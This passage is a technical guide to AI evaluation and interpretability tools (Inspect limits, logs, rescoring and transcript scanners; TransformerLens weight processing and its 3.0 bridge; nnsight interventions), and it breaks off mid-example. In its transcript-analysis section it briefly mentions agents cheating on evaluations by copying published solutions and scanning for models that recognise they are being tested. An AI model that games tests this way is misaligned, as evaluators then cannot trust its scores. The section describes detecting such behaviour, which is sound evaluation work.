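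Token limits count both input and output by default, and Inspect sends the whole conversation again in every round. Suppose each round makes the conversation 1,000 tokens longer. The model processes 1,000 tokens in the first round, 2,000 in the second, and 496,000 in total over 31 rounds. A limit of 500,000 therefore stops the run at round 32, when the conversation is only about 32,000 tokens long. Researchers can count only output tokens, or count each input token as a fraction of a token, such as a tenth. A cost limit weights tokens by their prices, which the researcher has to supply.

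Inspect has two limits on running time. The time limit counts all elapsed time, while the working limit leaves out time spent waiting, for example for an overloaded service to accept a request. The working limit is fairer to a model that runs on a busy day, but Inspect can't track all the work done inside a sandbox, so UK AISI advises setting a time limit as well.

### How a limit changes a score

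A low score may mean that the model can't do the tasks, or that it ran out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations. They ran six models with a ReAct-style agent in Inspect, on tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They ran each model five times on every task in each of two conditions, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. They also drew on earlier cybersecurity tests with caps of 50 and 100 million tokens.

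UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased performance on the software tasks by about 25%. In the main cybersecurity suite, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. With a smaller cap, the evaluation would have recorded those tasks as failures, although the models could do them.

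The effect is larger for estimates of time horizon. UK AISI measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on the cybersecurity suite, this horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. UK AISI also found that newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a low cap can understate the improvement from older to newer models.

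The models had other unusual advantages in these runs. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and, in one of the two conditions, told the model whether each submission was correct. They report that repeated submissions helped on all the benchmarks. A model that can submit only once may gain less from a larger budget.

More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, ran DeepSeek v4 Flash with cost caps of $2.10 and $4.20. The score was 0.9 percentage points higher with the larger cap, but the interval ran from −4.9 to +6.9, so the data are compatible with no gain or with a gain of almost 7 points.

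If researchers record how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded, they can calculate the score at any lower token cap without new runs. *Beyond Success Rate* applies this method to cost, counting a success only if it came before the run had spent $0.80. The method assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower cap, but an agent that knows its budget might have worked faster or submitted earlier.

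### Agents written outside Inspect

A company may want to test the agent that its programmers already use, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI. A separate package, Inspect SWE, installs these programs in the sandbox. In the date task, the researcher would replace `react(tools=[bash()])` with `claude_code()` and leave the rest unchanged. When the agent sends a request to a model, a connection called a bridge passes it to Inspect, which by default sends it to the model under evaluation, so Claude Code can run with an OpenAI model, for example. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a similar bridge connects agents built with the programming frameworks LangChain and AutoGen.

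Inspect records these agents' model requests and counts them towards the limits. It has less control over the commands that an outside agent runs in the sandbox on its own, and it may not count the time those commands take as working time. The bridge also needs frequent repair. For example, UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a 31 October fix for a bug that made a limit on one bridged agent end the whole sample instead of just that agent.

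Inspect also has a "human agent", which lets a person do the same computing tasks in place of a model. Researchers can use the person's results as a baseline for the models' scores.

### The log

Inspect writes a log for every task it runs, even if the run fails. The file starts with the task, the model, the solver, the generation settings and the overall results. For each sample, it then records the input, target, output, score, any error, the number of turns and a transcript of events. In the date task, the transcript would include the original text of `dates.py`, the commands that changed it and the results of the model's own tests.

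According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a report on UK AISI's own agent tests, a model's message in a transcript can have up to three parts: reasoning, ordinary text and a tool call. In the set-up the report describes, the agent didn't send the reasoning back to the model in later rounds. Inspect lets the researcher choose whether to send back all of the reasoning, only the latest part or none.

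Agent logs can reach several gigabytes. In the date task, each model call after the first repeats everything in the previous one, and Inspect used to store all these copies. UK AISI's *Log Files* guide explains that newer versions store each repeated message once and compress the file more, which makes logs for typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller. By default, Inspect keeps the exact data it exchanged with the provider only for the first few calls and any that failed.

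The command `inspect view` opens the logs in a web browser. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* guide shows how to go from the table of samples to a single conversation and the reasons for its score. The viewer updates as new evaluations run, so a researcher can spot a broken tool early and stop the run before paying for thousands of useless model calls.

### Changing scores after the run

If the researcher finds a mistake in a scorer, she can correct it and rescore the saved answers by running `inspect score` followed by the name of the log. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* guide describes two modes, one that adds the new scores beside the old ones and one that replaces them. Keeping both sets of scores is useful for comparing graders. Someone who suspects that a grading model is too strict can have three others grade the same answers, and pay only for the grading.

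This doesn't work directly for the date task. Its scorer needs the repaired file, and Inspect deletes the container at the end of the run unless the researcher tells it not to. The scorer could avoid the problem by copying the final `dates.py` into the log.

A researcher can also correct a single score by hand. Inspect keeps the original score, can record who made the change and why, and recalculates the averages. Rescoring a log from someone else can be unsafe. UK AISI's *inspect score* page warns that the command runs code named in the log, so a malicious file could run harmful code on the user's computer.

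### Searching transcripts

A pass rate doesn't show why an agent passed or failed, and UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* argues that pass rates alone can hide important differences. An agent may fail because a tool is broken or because the model refuses the request, and UK AISI notes that neither failure necessarily reflects what the model can do. A pass can also mislead, for example if the agent found a published solution online.

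Inspect has commands for correcting results after a reviewer reads the transcripts. UK AISI's *inspect log* page lists `exclude`, which removes samples from the averages, and `zero`, which scores them as empty attempts. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, but the reviewer finds that it copied published solutions in 6 of the passes and that a broken tool caused 10 of the failures. Zeroing the 6 copied solutions and excluding the 10 tasks with the broken tool gives 54 out of 90, which is still 60%. The two errors cancel out here, but they might not in a comparison with another model.

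Reading every transcript soon becomes impractical. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for cheating in its own agent evaluations, it had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read all the transcripts, so it used Inspect to build a system in which language models review them. Once reviewers look for cheating, a pass no longer automatically counts as evidence of skill, because someone also has to check how the agent passed.

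UK AISI and Meridian Labs have since released a general tool for this work, Inspect Scout. The researcher writes a scanner, a small program that examines each transcript. Some scanners look for a pattern in the text, such as an error message that appears whenever a tool is broken. Others put a question to a language model. This one, adapted from an example by the UK AI Security Institute, looks for refusals:

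```python
@scanner(messages="all")
def refusal():
    return llm_scanner(
        question="Did the assistant refuse to help with the request?",
        answer="boolean",
    )
```

The scanner returns true or false for each transcript. It can run during an evaluation or later on saved logs. Researchers can change the question to look for cheating, or for signs that the model recognised that it was being tested. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* page, the tool also reads transcripts from other systems, including Claude Code.

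Scanners, like grading models, make mistakes, and the mistakes matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a scanner finds 9 of them but also flags 2% of the honest ones. It flags about 29 transcripts, about 20 of them false alarms. Someone still has to read the 29, but that is far less work than reading all 1,000.

Researchers can estimate such error rates with human labels, as they do for grading models, and Scout has functions for this. A joint paper by UK AISI, CAISI and other evaluators, which NIST describes, recommends designing and validating a scanner repeatedly. The labelled set has to include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, because any cheating it missed is in those transcripts.

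## How TransformerLens exposes a model's internals

TransformerLens is a Python library that lets researchers read and change a model's activations. An Inspect log records what the model wrote and which tools it called, but not the activations that led to them. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He writes in its README that there was plenty of good open-source software for using and training models but very little for working out how they compute their answers. He took much of the interface from Garcon, a tool Anthropic's researchers had built for the same purpose.

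### One implementation for every model

Most researchers load open-weight models with software from the company Hugging Face. The software has separate code for each architecture, or model design, each with its own names for the model's parts. For example, the first layer is `transformer.h.0` in GPT-2 and `model.layers.0` in Llama.

Nanda instead wrote a single transformer, called `HookedTransformer`, with settings for the ways the supported models differ. When a researcher loads a model, the library downloads the weights from Hugging Face, rearranges them to fit `HookedTransformer`, and runs the model with its own code. The researcher can then run an experiment written for one model on another by changing the model's name. According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started* guide, the drawback is that code covering so many variants is hard to read.

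`HookedTransformer` has a hook point at each intermediate value that a researcher is likely to want. A hook point is a tiny module that returns its input unchanged, so it does nothing until someone attaches a function to it. PyTorch's own hooks only reach a module's inputs and outputs, but an attention head calculates its attention pattern partway through the attention module. The pattern is the weights that determine how much each token position reads from the others. Because Nanda wrote the attention code himself, he could put a hook point where the pattern is calculated.

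Each hook point has a name. These are a few from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a residual stream 768 numbers wide:

| Name | What it holds | Size for a prompt of *t* tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` | The residual stream entering the layer | *t* × 768 |
| `blocks.8.attn.hook_pattern` | The attention pattern of every head | 12 × *t* × *t* |
| `blocks.8.hook_mlp_out` | What the MLP adds to the residual stream | *t* × 768 |

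The numbering starts at 0, so `blocks.8` is the ninth layer.

### Caching and patching in a few lines

The following script patches the residual stream at one layer, using the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts from the first section:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
name = "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre"
clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The Eiffel Tower is in")

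def patch(resid, hook):
    resid[:, -1] = cache[name][:, -1]
    return resid

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    "The Colosseum is in", fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)]
)
paris = model.to_single_token(" Paris")
rome = model.to_single_token(" Rome")
print(logits[0, -1, paris] - logits[0, -1, rome])
```

`run_with_cache` does the clean run and returns the logits and an activation cache, a dictionary of saved activations keyed by hook point name. `run_with_hooks` runs the Colosseum prompt. When the computation reaches the ninth layer, the library calls `patch`, which replaces the residual stream at the last token with the one saved from the clean run. The script then prints the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". To test every layer, the researcher puts the patched run in a loop and changes the layer number in `name`.

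`run_with_hooks` removes its hooks when it finishes, so the user doesn't have to remove them separately. The spaces before "Paris" and "Rome" matter because the tokenizer uses different tokens for a word with and without a leading space.

The cache can get large. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the attention patterns of GPT-2 small contain 144 million numbers (12 layers × 12 heads × 1,000 × 1,000 tokens), compared with about 9 million for the residual stream entering each layer. The researcher can pass a filter so that the library saves only the activations she names, or stop the forward pass after the last layer she needs.

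Another common source of mistakes is the special token that TransformerLens adds to the start of a prompt by default, even for models that weren't trained with one. It shifts the rest of the prompt by one position, so a researcher who counts positions by hand may patch the wrong word. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* page explains that the token is added because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when nothing else in the prompt is relevant to them.

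### How the library rewrites the weights

`HookedTransformer` also changes a model's weights as it loads them. The changes make some activations easier to interpret and, where they are valid, leave the output probabilities the same.

They are particularly useful for direct logit attribution. Because the final residual stream is a sum, a researcher can take what one attention head added to it, multiply that by the output map (the matrix that converts the final vector into logits), and see how much that head raised the logit of "Paris". A step called layer normalisation complicates this calculation because it comes between the sum and the output map. GPT-2 also applies layer normalisation before every attention part and every MLP.

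Layer normalisation takes a residual vector $x$ and does four things. It subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by the root mean square of what remains, multiplies each number by a learned scale, and adds a learned bias. If $w$ is the scale, $b$ is the bias and $\odot$ means multiplying number by number, then

$$x_1 = x - \text{mean}(x), \qquad x_2 = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x_1^2)}}, \qquad \text{output} = x_2 \odot w + b$$

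A linear map with matrix $W$ and bias $c$ always comes next. Multiplying out the two steps gives

$$(x_2 \odot w + b)\,W + c = x_2\,W_{\text{eff}} + c_{\text{eff}}$$

where $W_{\text{eff}}$ is $W$ with each row multiplied by the matching number in $w$, and $c_{\text{eff}} = c + bW$. TransformerLens calculates these once and stores them in place of $W$ and $c$. Layer normalisation then only has to centre the vector and divide. This is called folding.

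Doubling $x_1$ leaves $x_2$ unchanged, so the division isn't linear and can't be folded. TransformerLens' *further comments*, a set of notes on the algebra, suggests treating the divisor as a constant, since it is the same for the whole residual vector at a given token. This approximation is reasonable for a head that contributes a small part of the vector, but less safe for one that contributes enough to change the divisor noticeably.

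Every part of the model subtracts the residual stream's mean before reading the stream, so the mean never affects the model's output. Centring removes the mean in advance. TransformerLens adjusts every matrix and bias that writes to the stream so that what they write has a mean of zero. It also centres the matrices that read from the stream, which doesn't change their results because their input, $x_2$, has a mean of zero.

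The library then centres the output map by subtracting the average over the vocabulary from each row. Without this step, a head that adds 10 to every logit would appear to give "Paris" a large boost in direct logit attribution, even though it has no effect on the probabilities.

The last default step concerns attention. Each head computes a value vector at every position, averages these vectors using the weights in its attention pattern, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. In some models the value vectors include a constant bias. The weights in the pattern add up to 1, so the constant comes through the average unchanged, whatever the head attends to. TransformerLens moves it out of the heads and into the bias of the whole attention part:

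$$b_O^{\text{new}} = b_O + \sum_{h} b_V^{h}\, W_O^{h}$$

Here $b_O$ is the attention part's original bias, $b_V^h$ is the value bias of head $h$, and $W_O^h$ is its output matrix.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens, "Paris" and "Rome". At the end of the forward pass, the residual stream is (5, 1). The final layer normalisation has scale (2, 1) and bias (−1, 1), and the output map uses the first number as the logit of "Paris" and the second as the logit of "Rome".

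With the original weights, layer normalisation subtracts the mean, 3, to get (2, −2), and divides by 2 to get (1, −1). Multiplying by the scale gives (2, −1), and adding the bias gives (1, 0). The logits are 1 and 0, so the probability of "Paris" is $e^1/(e^1 + e^0)$, or 73.1%.

With the processed weights, the layers write centred vectors, so the residual stream is already (2, −2). Layer normalisation only divides by 2, which gives (1, −1). The scale and bias are now in the output map. For "Paris", it multiplies the first number by 2 and subtracts 1. For "Rome", it multiplies the second number by 1 and adds 1. This would give 1 and 0 again, but centring the output map also subtracts their average, 0.5, leaving 0.5 and −0.5.

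| | Original weights | Processed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | (5, 1) | (2, −2) |
| After layer normalisation | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Logits | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Probabilities | 73.1%, 26.9% | 73.1%, 26.9% |

Everything differs except the last row. (With two numbers, centring and dividing always gives either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), unless the numbers are equal. A residual stream of 768 numbers keeps far more information.)

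### Where centring is invalid

Many newer models, including Llama, use a simpler method called RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without first subtracting the mean, so the mean affects the result. Applied to (5, 1), RMSNorm divides by √13 and gives about (1.39, 0.28). Applied to the centred vector (2, −2), it gives (1, −1). If the output map again reads off the two numbers, with no scale or bias, the probability of "Paris" is 75% without centring and 88% with it, so centring changes the model's output. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* page, users can still fold the scale of an RMSNorm model but should switch off centring and the folding of biases.

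Centring the output map also has an exception. Models such as Gemma 2 pass their logits through a curve that keeps them within a cap, and shifting every logit by the same amount before this curve changes the differences between them after it. With a cap of 30, logits of 30 and 0 become about 22.8 and 0. The centred logits, 15 and −15, become about 13.9 and −13.9, so the gap between them is about 27.7 instead of 22.8.

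In other cases a single layer causes the problem. According to the change notes in the project's code repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, the ModernBERT decoder has no normalisation before its first attention layer. That layer's input therefore still includes the mean of the residual stream, so TransformerLens turns off both folding and centring for the whole model.

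### Activations from two libraries

Saving GPT-2's residual stream with an ordinary PyTorch hook on Hugging Face's model gives the equivalent of (5, 1), while using `HookedTransformer` with its defaults gives the equivalent of (2, −2). Both are correct ways to use the same model, and whether the difference matters depends on the experiment.

Activation patching gives the same result with the original or the processed weights, apart from rounding, as long as both runs use the same set. A probe trained on one version of the residual stream may not work on the other. In the two-number example, a probe that adds the numbers outputs 6 on the original stream and 0 on the processed one. A probe trained on the original stream could even learn to rely on the mean, which the model never uses.

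Steering can also give different results with the processed weights. Suppose a researcher rescales the vector (5, 1) to length 1 before steering with it. Most of its length lies in the mean, which layer normalisation removes. The centred vector, (2, −2), has no such component, so it steers about 1.8 times as strongly when rescaled to length 1. Researchers also sometimes set a head's output to zero to see what the model does without it. This removes the head's constant bias with the original weights but not with the processed ones, because the library has moved the bias out of the head.

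A paper that reports the lengths of activations, a probe's weights or the strength of a steering vector therefore needs to give the processing settings along with the model's name.

### Why the original design fell behind

The single implementation worked well while most open-weight models resembled GPT-2. As their designs diverged, someone had to rewrite the forward pass of each new architecture inside `HookedTransformer`. In the 2024 announcement *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer reported that missing models were among users' most common complaints, and that many people who wanted to add a model didn't know how.

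It was also hard to make the rewritten models produce the same logits as Hugging Face's. For example, according to TransformerLens' *Releases* page, version 2.9.0 fixed a fault that made Bloom models generate strange text when the library reused saved results from earlier tokens. Such errors are a serious problem for interpretability because a researcher could spend weeks explaining behaviour that comes from the library, not the model. The maintainers could test small models automatically, but even the smallest Llama had 7 billion parameters, which made routine testing difficult.

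Meyer listed several possible solutions, including plug-ins for individual models and a general wrapper around Hugging Face's code. He thought it very likely that none of them would be the answer, but the wrapper became the basis of version 3.0.

### TransformerBridge

Version 3.0, which Larson announced on 17 April 2026, introduced `TransformerBridge`. It runs Hugging Face's own implementation of a model and adds TransformerLens's hook points around it. For each architecture, an adapter records which Hugging Face modules are the embedding, the layers, and each layer's attention, MLP and normalisation.

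When a researcher loads a model, the bridge downloads its configuration, weights and tokenizer and selects the adapter for its architecture. The bridge then translates the configuration into TransformerLens's terms, so that `n_layers` always means the number of layers, and registers the hook points. To support a new architecture, contributors now only have to describe where the model's parts are, instead of rewriting its arithmetic.

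The bridge still replaces some of Hugging Face's code. For some architectures it recomputes attention itself, because the original doesn't expose everything researchers want to hook. The old kind of error can therefore still occur. While adding the model GLM-4.7-Flash, contributors found that one of these replacements ignored a setting for how the model encodes token positions. Its results differed from Hugging Face's by about 0.005 until they corrected it.

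### Models that load and models that pass the tests

At launch, Larson said the bridge covered 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0. The bridge should be able to load those 9,000 models, but they have not necessarily been tested. According to TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper* page, the project lists a model as supported if the architecture named in its configuration matches an adapter, even if nobody has run the model. The list records verification separately, and researchers can filter for verified models.

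TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module* page describes the verification suite, which has four phases:

1. Compare the bridge with the original Hugging Face model.
2. Compare the bridge with `HookedTransformer`.
3. Repeat that comparison with processed weights.
4. Have the model generate text, and use GPT-2 to score its quality.

By default, one run of the suite tests up to ten unverified models from each architecture, starting with the most downloaded. With 48 architectures, that is at most 480 models, or about 5% of the 9,000. Large models are harder to test because the first phase holds two copies of the model in memory. At the suite's default of 4 bytes per parameter, two copies of a 70-billion-parameter model need 560 GB.

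When a model is too big to test directly, contributors often test a miniature with the same architecture and random weights. They tested the MiniMax-M2 adapter this way, got exactly the same logits as Hugging Face's code, and listed the full-size models as unverified. Such a test can show that the adapter connects the parts correctly, but not that a particular large model loads and runs without problems.

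The fourth phase, which scores text quality, is the hardest to interpret. M2M100, a translation model, scored only 38.6 out of 100, although it generated exactly the same tokens in TransformerLens as in Hugging Face's software. The test covers only English and hadn't told the model which language to translate into.

The suite has also missed real faults. In 2026, contributors found that turning on the old weight processing crashed the bridge for GLM models. For StarCoder2, a family of coding models, the processing ran without an error but changed the log-probabilities by 0.032, slightly over the limit of 0.03. The tests that would have caught both faults ran only alongside a comparison with `HookedTransformer`, which the maintainers had left out of their large verification runs. A researcher who plans to use processed weights can check for such faults by comparing the model's log-probabilities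 before and after processing.

### Moving an experiment to version 3.0

To use the bridge, the patching script above needs a new import and a new loading line:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The rest of the script stays the same. The last line turns on the weight processing that `HookedTransformer` applied by default. Without it, the bridge keeps Hugging Face's weights, and its activations match those from an ordinary PyTorch hook. The TransformerLens migration guide calls this new default the biggest change in behaviour. It is easy to miss because the script runs without an error and gives the same probabilities with or without that line. A researcher can also switch individual processing steps on or off.

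Many hook points have new names. For example, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` is now `blocks.8.hook_in`, and `blocks.8.hook_resid_post` is now `blocks.8.hook_out`. The old names still work as aliases, although Larson says they may be removed in version 4.0.

Researchers should check the renamed hook `attn.hook_out` before relying on it. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* page gives it as the new name for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`, which were different quantities in `HookedTransformer`. There, `hook_attn_out` is what attention adds to the residual stream, and `hook_resid_mid` is the stream after the addition.

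Hooks with the same name can capture different activations in different architectures. In compatibility mode, several hooks at the entrance to attention capture the residual stream before normalisation. In models such as OLMo 2, which normalise after each sublayer instead of before it, the same hooks capture the stream after attention. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models lack the separate hooks for the inputs to a head's queries, keys and values.

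### Lost options and later releases

Researchers using the bridge at launch could no longer split a model across several GPUs, choose whether to move it to a GPU on loading, load only its first few layers, or set the maximum prompt length. The loss of multi-GPU loading mattered most for large models, which were also the models users most often lacked in earlier versions. Later 3.x releases restored the multi-GPU and prompt-length options. They also let researchers load checkpoints saved during training, for model families such as Pythia that publish them, to see when a behaviour first appears.

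The bridge also has to start every forward pass at the first layer, because Hugging Face's code controls the order of the layers. With `HookedTransformer`, a researcher could save the residual stream entering the ninth layer and start later passes from there, skipping two thirds of GPT-2 small's layers. The maintainers decided that a workaround to allow this in the bridge would be too fragile. The bridge can still stop a pass early.

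Coverage has grown quickly since the launch, and by September 2026 the project listed more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families. Some aren't transformers, such as Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, and HyenaDNA, which models genetic sequences. Larson had planned to have Claude draft new adapters, and the notes on one large batch from the summer list Claude Fable 5 as a co-author.

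`HookedTransformer` still works in version 3, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* page warns that the next major version will remove it. To repeat an older study after that, researchers will have to install the version the study used, or move its code to the bridge and turn on compatibility mode.

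## How nnsight inserts experiment code into a model's computation

nnsight is a Python library that lets researchers read and change activations in a PyTorch model while leaving the model's code, and the names of its parts, as they are. The hook in the first section set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10, which inverted the meaning of the model's answer. Here is the same experiment in the syntax of nnsight 0.8.4, which was on PyPI, the Python package index, in late November 2026:

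```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

lm = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", dispatch=True)
part = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with lm.trace("The truth is the"):
    part.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    logits = lm.output.logits.save()

print(lm.tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax()))
```

The indented lines, called the tracing block, are the experiment. One sets the three neurons at the last token, and the other keeps the logits so the program can print the model's answer afterwards. The `dispatch=True` setting loads the weights immediately. Without it, nnsight starts with a version of the model that has the shape of every part but no weights.

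Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues count six lines of code for this intervention with hooks and three with nnsight. The difference grows when an experiment involves several places in the model. With hooks, the researcher writes a function for each place, passes values between the functions, and removes every hook at the end. An nnsight tracing block can read and change values at any number of places, and nnsight attaches and removes the hooks itself.

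Python can't run this block in the usual way because the model hasn't started when the program reaches the line that changes `part.input`, so the input to that part of layer 16 doesn't exist yet. The original nnsight recorded the experiment as a graph and ran it later. Current versions run the researcher's code alongside the model, pausing the code whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet.

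### The intervention graph

Each node in a computation graph is either a variable, which holds a value, or an operation, which computes new values from existing ones. Arrows run from a variable to the operations that use it, and from an operation to the variable it produces. The graph of a model's forward pass has no cycles, because no value can depend on itself. In nnsight, the operations are PyTorch modules, such as an attention layer or an MLP.

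The experiment is a second, usually much smaller graph, with variables $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two sets of arrows connect it to the model:

$$\text{getters } \mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \text{setters } \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

A getter carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter carries a result back. In the example, a getter passes the input of `down_proj` to an operation that sets three of the input's numbers to 10, and a setter passes the altered input to `down_proj`. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the term "interleaving" for joining the two graphs.

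The combined graph must not contain a cycle either, so an intervention can't use a value that depends on the intervention's own result. Suppose an intervention has a getter from the model variable $v_i$ to its own operation $a'_j$, and a setter from its own variable $v'_k$ to the model operation $a_l$. Then there can be no path from $a_l$ to $v_i$, or from $v'_k$ back to $a'_j$.

The example also reads the model's final output, which does depend on `down_proj`. This is allowed because the reading is a separate intervention that saves the output and passes nothing back into the model.

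Reading layer 5 to change layer 20 is valid, because the model computes layer 5 first:

```python
with lm.trace(prompt):
    early = lm.model.layers[5].output
    lm.model.layers[20].output[:] = early
```

Reading layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same pass is invalid. Layer 20's output depends on layer 5's, so the new value for layer 5 would depend on itself. The researcher can still run this experiment with two passes:

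```python
with lm.trace(prompt):
    late = lm.model.layers[20].output.save()

with lm.trace(prompt):
    lm.model.layers[5].output[:] = late
    logits = lm.output.logits.save()
```

By the second pass, `late` is just a stored array of numbers. Changing layer 5 no longer affects it, so there is no cycle.

### How the original version built the graph

In the design Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, `part.input` returned a placeholder for a value that didn't exist yet. Every operation on a placeholder added a node to the graph and returned another placeholder. nnsight wrapped 217 basic PyTorch operations to record experiments this way.

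At the end of the block, nnsight attached hooks to the modules that the experiment used and started the forward pass. Each time a hook ran, nnsight executed the piece of the graph that depended on that module. It deleted each value once no remaining node needed it. Calling `.save()` on a value added a node that never stopped needing it, so nnsight kept the value.

The graph was data rather than a running program, so nnsight could write it to a file in JSON, a common text format. A researcher could store the file, track changes to it, or send it to another machine.

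Placeholders had no numbers in them before the model ran, so an ordinary Python `if` couldn't test whether an activation was above 5. Loops had a similar problem. In one of the paper's training examples, the loop over the data has to use a special nnsight function instead of a plain `for`.

### How current versions run the code

Version 0.6.2 runs the researcher's code directly. According to NDIF's *nnsight* page for that version, the code gets real tensors (PyTorch's arrays of numbers), not placeholders. For the three-neuron example, the process goes as follows:

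1. nnsight captures the code of the tracing block as a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program, and skips the block itself.
2. It runs the captured code in a worker thread, a strand of the program that can pause independently of the rest. The code reaches `part.input` and waits.
3. The model runs up to `down_proj` in layer 16. A PyTorch hook there passes the real input to the waiting code, which sets the three neurons to 10.
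4. The code goes on to `lm.output` and waits again, while the model computes the rest of the forward pass with the altered input.
5. The model produces its output, and the code saves the logits. The main program can now use them.

NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.8.4 describes the same behaviour. A line such as `print(part.input.max())` inside the block therefore prints a number, which an ordinary `if` statement can test.

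As in the graph design, nnsight wraps every module in an object with `.input` and `.output`, and uses hooks to connect the experiment to the model. Reading `.output` acts as a getter, and assigning to it acts as a setter. Cycles are still impossible, because a block can only use values that the model has already computed, and its changes only affect later computation.

However, the new design is stricter about order. Suppose a researcher only wants to save the outputs of layers 20 and 5, and writes the line for layer 20 first. The graph for this experiment has no cycle, so it would be valid under the original rule. In current versions, the code waits for layer 20, and by the time it reaches the line for layer 5, the model has already run that layer. The rule in NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* guide is to access a model's internals in the order the model executes them. This also applies within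 a layer, so in GPT-2 the code has to access the attention output before the MLP output.

| | Graph design | Versions 0.6.2 and 0.8.4 |
|---|---|---|
| `.output` inside the block | A placeholder | The real tensor |
| Each line of the experiment | nnsight records it and runs it later | Python runs it when its values are ready |
| Order of access | Any order without a cycle | The order of the forward pass |

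### Sending an experiment to another machine

Adding `remote=True` to the `trace` call sends the experiment to NDIF's servers instead of running it locally. The original version of nnsight sent the graph as JSON. The current version captures the block's code instead, so the request has to include that code and any values it uses from outside the block, such as a list of neurons. The server therefore has to run code from strangers, which makes safety harder to ensure.

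A request can contain much more than one forward pass. Researchers can group several traces in a session so that later traces can use values from earlier ones on the same machine. In the two-pass experiment above, a session would avoid downloading layer 20's output and uploading it again.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also give an example that trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the last MLP of Llama 3.1 70B. The training data are 100 copies of a blank prompt, each with "Paris" as the right answer. The session contains the data, the training loop and the optimiser, which updates the adapter's weights. These weights start out on the remote machine, and the researcher downloads them after training.

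### Gradients

Attribution patching, which the first section described, needs the gradient of a logit difference with respect to an activation. In nnsight, the researcher reads the activation during the forward pass, then opens a second block for the backward pass:

```python
with lm.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
    hidden = lm.model.layers[16].output
    logits = lm.output.logits[0, -1]
    with (logits[paris] - logits[rome]).backward():
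        grad = hidden.grad.save()
```

Here `paris` and `rome` are the numbers of those two tokens in the vocabulary. `grad` has one number for each number in `hidden`.

The researcher has to read `hidden` before the logits. If she asks for layer 16's output inside the backward block, the code fails because the forward pass is already over. To take gradients of two quantities from the same forward pass, she adds `retain_graph=True` to the first backward pass so that PyTorch keeps the intermediate results it needs for the second.

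Experiments can change gradients as well as read them. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set one layer's gradient to zero and double another's during the backward pass.

### Generating several tokens

Each new token takes its own forward pass, so the code has to specify which passes an intervention applies to. nnsight does this with a loop over the steps:

```python
import nnsight

with lm.generate("The truth is the", max_new_tokens=5) as tracer:
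    tokens = nnsight.save([])
    for step in tracer.iter[:5]:
        if step == 2:
            part.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
        tokens.append(lm.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1))
```

Step numbering starts at 0, so this changes the three neurons only while the model generates the third token. The change can still affect later tokens, because the model takes its earlier output as input. For steering, the researcher would leave out the `if` and add a vector at every step.

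The loop could also use `tracer.iter[:]`, without the 5, to cover every step. But then the code keeps waiting for another step after the model has finished, so any lines below the loop in the same block never run.

### Several prompts in one pass

GPUs work more efficiently on several prompts at once, and putting two prompts in the same pass also makes patching shorter. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues do this with Llama 3.1 8B. In current syntax, their experiment looks like this:

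```python
prompts = ["The Colosseum is located in the city of",
           "The Louvre is located in the city of"]

with lm.trace(prompts):
    stream = lm.model.layers[5].output
    stream[1, louvre] = stream[0, colosseum]
    logits = lm.output.logits[1, -1].save()
```

`colosseum` and `louvre` are the positions of the last token of each landmark's name. Row 0 of the batch supplies the activation, and row 1 is the patched run. The patch changes the answer to the Louvre prompt from "Paris" to "Rome". If the prompts differ in token count, the software pads the shorter one, which can shift its token positions.

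Keeping track of row numbers becomes error-prone with many prompts. nnsight therefore lets the researcher give each prompt its own block, called an invoke:

```python
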